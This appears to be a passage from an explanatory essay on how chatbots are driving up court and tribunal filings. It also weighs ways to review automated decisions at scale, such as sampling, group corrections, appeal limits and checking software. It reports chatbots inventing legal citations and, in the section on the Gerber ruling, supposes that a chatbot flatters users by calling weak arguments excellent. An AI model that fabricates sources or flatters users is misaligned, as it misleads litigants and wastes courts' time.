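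- **Nearly everywhere.** In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise. The share of self-represented plaintiffs was almost flat before ChatGPT, then grew by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. This steady acceleration looks more like people gradually adopting a tool than like a single change in the law. But everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so neither study has a comparison group, and neither proves what caused the rise.

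Social Security cases, where people like Eldridge challenge decisions about their benefits, are an important exception. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points in these cases and by 3.7 points in immigration cases. A share can fall because lawyers file more, and an increase may still come, since benefit claimants have to go through the agency's own appeals before they reach a federal court. So far, though, these figures don't show that chatbots have caused a surge in benefit appeals to the federal courts.

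### Finding AI in the filings

Shah and Levy ran 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of the complaints from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. The single false alarm in 800 older complaints is good evidence against the first concern for typical legal documents. It is weaker evidence for complaints by people without lawyers, because the archive Shah and Levy used contains relatively few such complaints.

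In November 2026, researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and its RegLab published *Detection Objection*, a study of complaints in four US state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains how they approached the problem:

1. They needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They used filings in which judges had found invented citations, from a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin.
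2. They combined these with a set of control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Existing detectors either failed on it or needed a lot of tuning.
3. They developed a method called ScoreMix to calibrate the detectors. It estimates how many new filings resemble the ones with invented citations more than they resemble filings from before ChatGPT.

Depending on its calibration settings, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of complaints as AI-written in the same 2026 set from Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley. The table uses invented detection rates to show how both results could be consistent with the same true share of AI-written complaints.

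| Setting | Flags among known AI filings (invented) | Flags among pre-ChatGPT filings (invented) | Flags among 2026 complaints | Implied AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0% | 10% | one-third |
| Lenient | 100% | 97% | 98% | one-third |

The strict setting catches only 30% of AI filings, so a result of 10% means that about a third of the complaints involved AI. The lenient setting would flag 97% of complaints if none involved AI and 100% if all did. A result of 98% is a third of the way from 97% to 100%, so it also means that about a third involved AI. In practice the lenient setting would be useless, because an error of one percentage point would move the estimate by a third of all complaints.

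After calibration, the researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and adds that the figures leave out debt collection cases.

The researchers describe their estimates as conservative, which seems fair because their examples of AI writing come from people who didn't check their citations. If a careful user rewrites the chatbot's draft, the result may look more like something a person wrote in 2019. But a sign of AI assistance doesn't mean the claim depended on AI. Some of these people would have sued anyway and used a chatbot to tidy up their paragraphs.

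Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72% of complaints filed without a lawyer in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints did too. If the share among all complaints is only a little over a third, lawyers must have filed most of the complaints, and so probably most of the AI-assisted ones.

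Total case numbers are weaker evidence about AI use in state courts. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, and that court administrators don't know whether AI was responsible. It probably wasn't, since only 1% of the federal complaints from 2023 tested positive for AI, and many contract cases in state courts are debt claims by companies that already had lawyers and standard forms.

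### Britain's employment tribunals

Claims against employers in Britain rose by 39% in a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026.

In minutes of a meeting, the tribunals' presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, said AI was probably behind more complex claims, more requests to reconsider decisions, and inflated calculations of what workers were owed. They also mentioned applications for interim relief, in which a tribunal can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed worker until the case is over. Their account is more specific than the headline, which attributes the rise in claims to AI.

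The figures for interim relief are the strongest evidence that AI is affecting tribunals. Tribunals together used to receive about 20 applications a year, and most offices now receive a similar number every month. If ten offices each receive 20 a month, that is 2,400 a year, 120 times the earlier total. A chatbot that mentions interim relief to everyone who has lost a job could cause such an increase, whereas a weak economy might produce more dismissals but not so large a rise in one obscure type of application. Tribunals have to decide these applications as soon as practicable, which may delay other cases.

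More redundancies could explain the wider rise in claims, and so could publicity about new employment rights. Bringing a claim is free and losers rarely pay the other side's costs, but both were true before chatbots, so they can't explain a sudden increase by themselves. They do make it easy to bring a claim once a chatbot can write it.

Tribunals were also resolving cases more slowly, which added to the backlog. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, told Scottish Legal News that the system had lacked resources for many years and that some claims may not be heard until 2030 or later. Longer AI-written claims could explain part of the slowdown, but so could a shortage of judges.

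Councils and other public bodies in Britain also report more complaints, and longer ones. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes caseworkers whose workloads are growing without extra budget, and many public servants blame chatbots. Their accounts are worth taking seriously, especially on length, because they see the complaints every day. But they are poor evidence of how much of the increase AI caused, since people also complain more when services get worse.

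### Do the new claims succeed?

On the optimistic view, the newcomers resemble Asha: they have good claims and could never afford a lawyer. On the pessimistic view they resemble Ben, and their claims take up time that judges owe to other people. If most were like Ben, the results of self-represented cases should have become clearly worse. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days of filing:

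| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The mix has hardly changed, although the number of these cases roughly doubled, from 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900, so roughly one in four of the extra cases settled, compared with one in five before. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view. But a settlement doesn't prove that the claim was good, because some defendants pay a small sum to end a weak case when fighting it would cost more.

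Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI users. The study used writing style to identify self-represented complaints that AI had probably helped to write, in two broad groups of cases. These complaints contained more legal citations than the other self-represented complaints, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them and 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, AI-flagged plaintiffs won about three of 47 and the others won about 28 of 333. These numbers are too small to show a difference in win rates.

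The gap in dismissals may partly reflect timing. AI-flagged complaints are more common in recent months, and a recent case appears in the results only if it ended quickly. Quick endings are often dismissals, so the gap could shrink as slower cases finish. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by using the same 180-day window for every case, but they compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, rather than AI users with non-users.

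Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the data, compared with 70% of other complaints, so the new plaintiffs are not mainly serial litigants. They are not mainly the poorest either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, because there were so many more self-represented plaintiffs overall.

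Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice, since a chatbot can help somebody file a complaint without helping them get a remedy. Still, if twice as many people file and the success rate stays the same, about twice as many succeed.

### Are weak claims crowding out strong ones?

The new claims have created more work for federal courts but not yet a visible backlog, since cases are not taking longer than before. By mid-2025, each self-represented case generated on average 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. With the growth in cases, the total number of these entries per court was 158% higher than before AI.

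Cases with lawyers also grew, from an average of 18.2 entries to 22.5. Suppose a court used to have 11 self-represented cases and 89 with lawyers. Its self-represented cases would now generate about 290 more entries than before. Its cases with lawyers would generate about 380 more, even if their number stayed the same, and so would account for more than half of the increase. Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which each side writes more because the other does, and restrictions on people without lawyers would not stop it.

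If judges handle far more entries in the same time, each entry may get less attention. The appeal courts that took on the surge of immigration cases reversed fewer civil judgments, and litigants didn't seem to notice. A similar loss of attention could be happening now without affecting case durations.

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). This is plausible because a judge who receives a handwritten account of a bad landlord has to work out what legal claim it might contain, and a chatbot can at least put the facts in order and name the claim.

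Invented citations create work, because somebody has to search for a case that doesn't exist. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contains more than 2,000 decisions worldwide about AI-fabricated material, most involving people without lawyers. Software can help with the search but can't yet replace it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found that GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs. But its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false.

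### What judges did in 2026

**Bans on individuals.** On 18 November, a Florida appeal court told its clerk to reject all further filings from Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction, unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. That is about four a month, a pace a determined person could keep up without AI. A ban can stop someone like Jones, but it can do little about the overall growth in filings if most of the new plaintiffs are filing for the first time.

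**Fines and costs.** OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in March a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors, possibly a record. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

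People without lawyers rarely face such penalties. TechRound reports that at least 24 have had to pay since mid-2023, including an Illinois plaintiff whom a judge fined $1,500 in March. Self-represented people were involved in about 100,000 federal cases in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Even if all 24 penalties came from those cases, the risk was about one in 4,000. At those odds, the expected cost of a $1,500 fine is less than 40 cents, compared with a federal filing fee of $405. Unsurprisingly, Charlotin's count kept rising, from about 1,200 in early April to more than 2,000 by mid-November.

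Buckland wants English judges to make costs orders more often, under existing rules on unreasonable conduct. He would have courts warn people at the start of proceedings that they are responsible for whatever AI writes for them. He would also treat someone who honestly believes a chatbot differently from someone who keeps relying on a cited case after learning that it doesn't exist. The distinction is sensible, but judges would have to look into what each person knew, which takes up more of the time that costs orders are meant to save. His proposals would also change little in employment tribunals unless they became much more willing to award costs.

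On 7 October, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a man without a lawyer had told her that he used AI to prepare his submissions. She wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people whose AI-generated submissions are irrelevant, and will not always have time to explain at length why an argument is baseless. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) notes that Griffin did not identify any specific AI error in the case. She was describing a wider trend towards long, aggressive and sometimes incomprehensible filings, and only suspected that AI had written some of them.

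Griffin is right that a judge's time belongs to everyone waiting. But a judge can't tell that a submission is irrelevant without reading some of it, so her approach mainly saves the time spent writing an explanation. People without lawyers may need that explanation most, since a chatbot has probably told them that their argument is excellent. The approach is also risky for someone whose one good point is on page 60. A court could reduce that risk by first asking for a two-page summary, which chatbots are quite good at producing.

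## Alternatives to reviewing every case

Judges who receive more filings than they can read have mostly responded by restricting or penalising the people who file them. An authority whose software makes millions of decisions has other options, most of which cost far less than paying someone to spend an hour on each case. These options save money by leaving some people without individual review, and who is left out depends on the method.

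### Estimating errors from a sample

An authority can find out how often its program is wrong by drawing decisions at random and having people decide them again. The number it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the error rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, n, the number of cases to review, is 3,012. The formula does not include the total number of decisions. A more exact version does, but it gives nearly the same result, 3,003 for one million decisions and 3,012 for 100 million. At an hour per case, two people could review this many in less than a year. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or about 12,000.

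Reviewing a random sample of decisions shows how common errors are but corrects few of them. If a program makes 10 million decisions and 2% are wrong, 200,000 people are treated wrongly, and a sample of 3,000 decisions would identify about 60 of them.

A sample of all cases can also miss a fault that affects a small group. The 10,000 people whose surnames two databases spell differently make up 0.1% of 10 million cases, so a sample of 3,000 would include about three of them. Even if the program misjudged all three, three errors among 60 would look like chance. The authority would have to sample that group separately, which it can do only if somebody suspects a problem. The separate sample can be small. If 300 files contain no errors, the authority can be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below about 1%.

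The estimate also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Volunteers searching images for rare objects missed 30% of them. If reviewers miss errors at the same rate, a true error rate of 2% will appear as 1.4%, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin around the wrong figure. Hiding the program's answer from reviewers should help them catch more errors.

### Quality review for veterans

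The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from American veterans whose benefit claims have failed. For more than a decade, it picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and had staff attorneys check them for legal errors. An attorney who found an error wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

The Board chose decisions for checking at random, which created a natural experiment. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared checked and unchecked decisions among nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on later appeals or reversals. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the same researchers concluded that the Board used the programme mainly to give Congress and other overseers an appearance of accuracy. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's quality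 review office.

The Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had rated error-free, the court above reversed or returned three-quarters of them. The Board's figure could still be accurate, because if only 5% of those veterans appealed, the reversed or returned decisions would make up less than 4% of those rated error-free. The random comparison is better evidence because it also covers veterans who never appealed.

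Ho and colleagues think the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board was judged by its accuracy rate, and every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate, so recording errors conflicted with reporting good results. GAO, Congress's audit office, has also found shortfalls in how the Board calculates the rate. An authority that samples its own decisions has the same incentive to record few errors, which is a good reason to have somebody else define what counts as an error and publish the result.

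The judges also had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about an hour and a half per case. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

### Judging the system

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that lawyers are wrong to picture a social media platform as a court with a very long list of cases. The choices that matter most come earlier, when a platform decides how sensitive to make a filter, which errors to prefer and how many moderators to hire for each language. Reversing one removal changes none of those choices. Douek therefore wanted regulators to look at the process. Platforms would publish annual moderation plans, report on how well they followed them, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those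 responsible for growth or government relations.

The idea appeared earlier in benefits law, where Jerry Mashaw argued in the 1970s that claimants needed good management more than hearings. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer make a related argument about civil courts in *The New Due Process*, due for publication in 2027. They think a constitutional right to fair procedure should also cover how courts design their processes, because many people without lawyers can't use the opportunities a hearing gives them.

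Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. An audit can reveal problems that no single complaint would show, such as a filter that removes far too many posts in Maltese. But the platform also chooses the auditor, and the law leaves terms such as "systemic risk" vague enough that an auditor may check that an assessment exists without judging its quality.

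The main objection is that even a good system makes mistakes, and an audit does nothing for the people they harm. If a platform cuts its error rate from 4% to 2%, a shopkeeper whose account it wrongly closed is still out of business. Douek's argument is compatible with individual appeals, and the EU kept them alongside its audits.

### Correcting everyone at once

An authority can correct wrong decisions together when they share a cause. Australia did this with the averaged robodebts, but only after litigation. The authority needs a record of which version of the program, and which steps in it, produced each result. If one person with a mismatched surname then wins an appeal, the authority can fix the faulty step and rerun the files of all 10,000 people. Reviewers would read only the files that still need a judgement. If 500 do, the review takes 500 hours instead of 10,000, and nobody else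 has to appeal.

For this to happen, a reviewer who overturns a decision has to record whether the cause was something specific to the person or a step that other cases also went through, but many appeal systems record only who won.

Courts can order similar corrections. In August 2018, the American court that hears veterans' cases agreed to accept class actions about systemwide problems. American Constitution Society (2018) reported that veterans' groups had already filed several, including some about mass delays. Veterans could now challenge a shared fault that the Board's own quality review had not addressed.

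Deciding a group's cases together is harder when the facts differ. In a suit by victims of the Marcos regime in the Philippines, an American court examined 137 randomly chosen claims out of 9,541 and used them to work out compensation for the rest. An appeal court upheld this in 1996. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a comparable plan for women suing Walmart, calling it "Trial by Formula". Using averages makes a large case manageable, but it overpays people with weak claims and underpays those who suffered most.

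Test cases can also be unfair to people who take no part in them. When thousands of customers brought arbitration claims against one company, the procedure let three cases set precedents for everyone else, who had received no notice of them. A court found the process unconscionable under California law, partly for that reason, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Legal Systems Can Avoid the Pitfalls of Mass Arbitration* (2026). A group correction avoids most of this problem if it only helps people. If the rerun shows that some of the 10,000 received too much money, the authority should not reduce their payments without hearing from them first.

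### Limits on volume

A fee reduces the number of appeals, but it deters people who lack money at least as much as people with weak cases. Appealing a deportation order in the United States costs $1,030, up from $110 some years ago (Sury 2026, *New BIA Procedural Rules*). Someone with an excellent case and no savings may not find the money in time, although the law allows them to request a waiver. Refunding the fee to winners helps only people who could pay it. Another option is to charge the decision-maker. In 2025, Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charged firms £650 for most complaints and customers nothing, so a bank that made fewer mistakes could expect to pay less.

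One alternative is to cap a person's claims. Since 1996, American prisoners who have had three federal cases dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally hopeless must pay the full filing fee in advance to bring another, unless they face imminent danger of serious physical injury. This stops some habitual litigants, but it also stops a prisoner whose first three complaints were badly written and whose fourth is sound.

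It would be more useful for an authority to promise to issue no more adverse decisions than its staff can handle, given how many are contested. Suppose its reviewers can just keep up with 10 million decisions when 2% are contested. If that rate rose to 5%, the authority would have to stop at 4 million until it hired more reviewers or made fewer mistakes. This works for fines and debt notices, where only the authority loses if fewer are issued. It would work badly for benefit applications, because people above the cap would wait without any money.

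Another limit is to let machines grant requests but not refuse them, as Canada does with visitor visas. Doubtful cases then wait for a person to decide them, which delays people whose circumstances are unusual. The rule also makes sense only if granting a request harms nobody, and in a dispute between two parties, granting one side's request means refusing the other's. When Google grants a request to remove a search result, the publisher loses readers, and when YouTube grants a copyright claim, the uploader loses the video.

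### Ten days to appeal a deportation order

A tribunal can also keep the right to appeal but stop deciding most appeals on their merits. The US Board of Immigration Appeals, whose faster procedure in 2002 caused the flood of cases that Huang studied, is about to do this. EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), which the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts published in February, made four main changes:

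- **Dismissal by default.** One Board member dismisses each appeal unless that member refers it to the full Board and a majority votes to accept it within 10 days of filing. Previously, the Board had to decide an appeal on its merits unless it fell into a narrow category, such as late appeals.
- **A shorter deadline.** People have 10 days to appeal instead of 30, except in most asylum cases.
- **No late arguments.** Anyone who leaves an issue out of the notice of appeal loses it.
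- **Faster briefing.** In the appeals that the Board accepts, both sides file their arguments simultaneously within 20 days and normally can't reply to each other.

The volume of appeals is a serious argument for the change. Pending appeals rose from 37,285 in fiscal 2015 to 202,946 in fiscal 2025, and EOIR wanted the Board to concentrate on new or complex questions. EOIR said the Board had sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals in about two years. If those figures are complete, members were reading nearly 450 appeals for each one that succeeded. The Center for Immigration Studies' *CIS Comments on the Immigration Courts’ Appellate Efficiency Rule* supports the change because it would free the Board to work through its backlog.

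But the government had also reduced review capacity by cutting the Board from 28 authorised positions to 15 in 2025. It argued that a larger Board had not been more efficient. With 15 members, the backlog is about 13,500 appeals per member. With 28, it would be about 7,200.

In their *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges in Opposition to RIN 1125-AB37* (2026), fourteen former members of the Board dispute the figure of 123. They believe it counts only cases that staff entered under the code for "sustained". In the Board's public reading room, they found more than 450 sustained appeals from a shorter period. The figure also leaves out cases the Board sent back because the immigration judge had made a mistake. They estimate that there were thousands of these, perhaps tens of thousands. Adding 2,000 such cases would raise the success rate from 0.2% to about 4%, and adding 10,000 would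 raise it to 18%. The former members are naturally attached to their old work, but they explain the codes in detail, and an appeal that ends with an order to correct an error is plainly a success.

They also object that an appellant can't identify every error in 10 days without a transcript of the hearing. Immigration judges usually announce their decisions aloud as soon as a hearing ends. Only 33% of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026) adds that the short deadline is hardest on people in detention and those who don't speak English well, and warns that the exception for asylum will confuse them. The center's comment itself describes the exception backwards, which supports that warning.

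Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the first three changes on 8 March, the day before they were due to take effect. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), he ruled that the government should have asked for public comments first. He did not decide whether dismissal by default is lawful in itself. *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (Valdez, 2026) reports that the government then collected 1,615 comments and published a final rule on 17 November. All three changes return on 17 December. *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026) reports that the Board held on 23 November that it has no power to excuse a late appeal, even for a good reason. The lawsuit was on hold in June while the government prepared the final rule, so the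 court may still rule on the plaintiffs' other arguments.

Valdez reports that the government says members may still examine the file before dismissing an appeal. The February text required them to dismiss "without further consideration", and the timetable leaves little time for anything else. The Board decided roughly 28,000 appeals a year in the period that EOIR cited. If members referred one in ten, the full Board would have to vote on about 54 a week.

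The rule may also shift work to the federal courts. EOIR describes the Board's streamlining around 2000 as a success that raised its output by 50%. But after the Board streamlined again in 2002, two federal appeal courts received far more cases and reversed fewer civil judgments. The former members expect another surge. The government could at least measure how often dismissals are wrong by fully reviewing a random sample of dismissed appeals. About 860 would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within two percentage points.

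### Software that checks software

Programs already help with review. The US Social Security Administration uses one called Insight to check draft disability decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error, such as a finding that someone could do a job that their stated limitations rule out. A person decides what to do about each warning the program gives. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. A human arbitrator has to approve its rulings.

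Most measurements of accuracy come from experiments, not live disputes. GPT-5 raised many false alarms when Liu and colleagues had it check legal briefs, but a program like it could still help choose which files people read. Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a program catches 84% of them, as GPT-5 did with the planted errors, but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 658 files, 168 of them with real errors. People would read less than 7% of the files and could correct most of the errors.

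This calculation assumes that the checking program makes different mistakes from the deciding one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that this is often untrue. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If half of the 200 errors came from a misreading that both programs share, the checker would miss those 100 and 16 of the other 100. The two programs would agree on nearly every case, and a manager could easily take that as proof that both were right.

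Buying the second program from a different company may therefore help less than giving it different information. Neither a human nor a program could have worked out Mia's fortnightly pay from a yearly total, but either could have asked her employer for the payslips. An authority should also test the second program on files with known errors, including the kinds the deciding program is likely to make.

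### Ten million decisions and 125 reviewers

If people contest 2% of an authority's 10 million decisions and each appeal takes an hour to review, appeals take up all 200,000 hours its 125 reviewers have. The authority then learns only about mistakes that people noticed and had the energy to challenge.

It is better for people to read every appeal but spend less time on simple ones, such as those about a missing document, and more on those that raise new facts.

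| Work | Cases | Time per case | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple appeals | 150,000 | 30 minutes | 75,000 | 47 |
| Appeals with new facts or a question of judgement | 50,000 | 90 minutes | 75,000 | 47 |
| Random sample of all decisions, read by two people | 5,000 | 2 hours | 10,000 | 6 |
| Random samples of 400 from each of 25 groups | 10,000 | 1 hour | 10,000 | 6 |
| Unusual cases, before the decision takes effect | 30,000 | 1 hour | 30,000 | 19 |

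Two people would read each case in the general sample separately, without seeing the program's answer. Their reviews would allow a 2% error rate to be estimated to within about 0.4 percentage points and show how often reviewers disagree. The 25 groups would include people whose records conflict, and the authority would change some of the groups every year. Somebody outside the authority should choose the groups and publish the results.

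A case is unusual if the person has written something in the free-text box that no field on the form covers, or if the facts look unlike anything the program has handled before. Software can find these cases, but it will miss some cases where the program is wrong with high confidence, so the random samples are still necessary. If more than 30,000 people write something unusual, the cases with the most serious consequences should be reviewed first.

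The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose the program gets 200,000 decisions wrong, 30% of appeals succeed, and a fifth of the unusual cases need a different result. Appeals would then correct 60,000 decisions and the checks on unusual cases 6,000. If the group samples also revealed one faulty step that caused a quarter of all the errors, rerunning the affected files would correct roughly another 34,000. The 10,000 hours spent on group samples would then produce more than three corrections an hour, compared with 0.4 for appeals, but they would produce hardly any in a year when no shared fault turned up.

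About 100,000 people would still have an uncorrected wrong decision. The design also wouldn't satisfy a law like Germany's that requires a person to exercise discretion in every case. It would fit more easily with a law that provides a person on request.

The arrangement is most likely to fail when appeals increase. If chatbots doubled the share of decisions contested to 4%, appeals alone would need 300,000 hours, and managers would be tempted to take the time from the samples, because nobody outside would notice. The authority should protect the 50,000 hours for samples in advance. If appeals then doubled, it would have to hire 94 more reviewers or slow the program to 5 million decisions a year.
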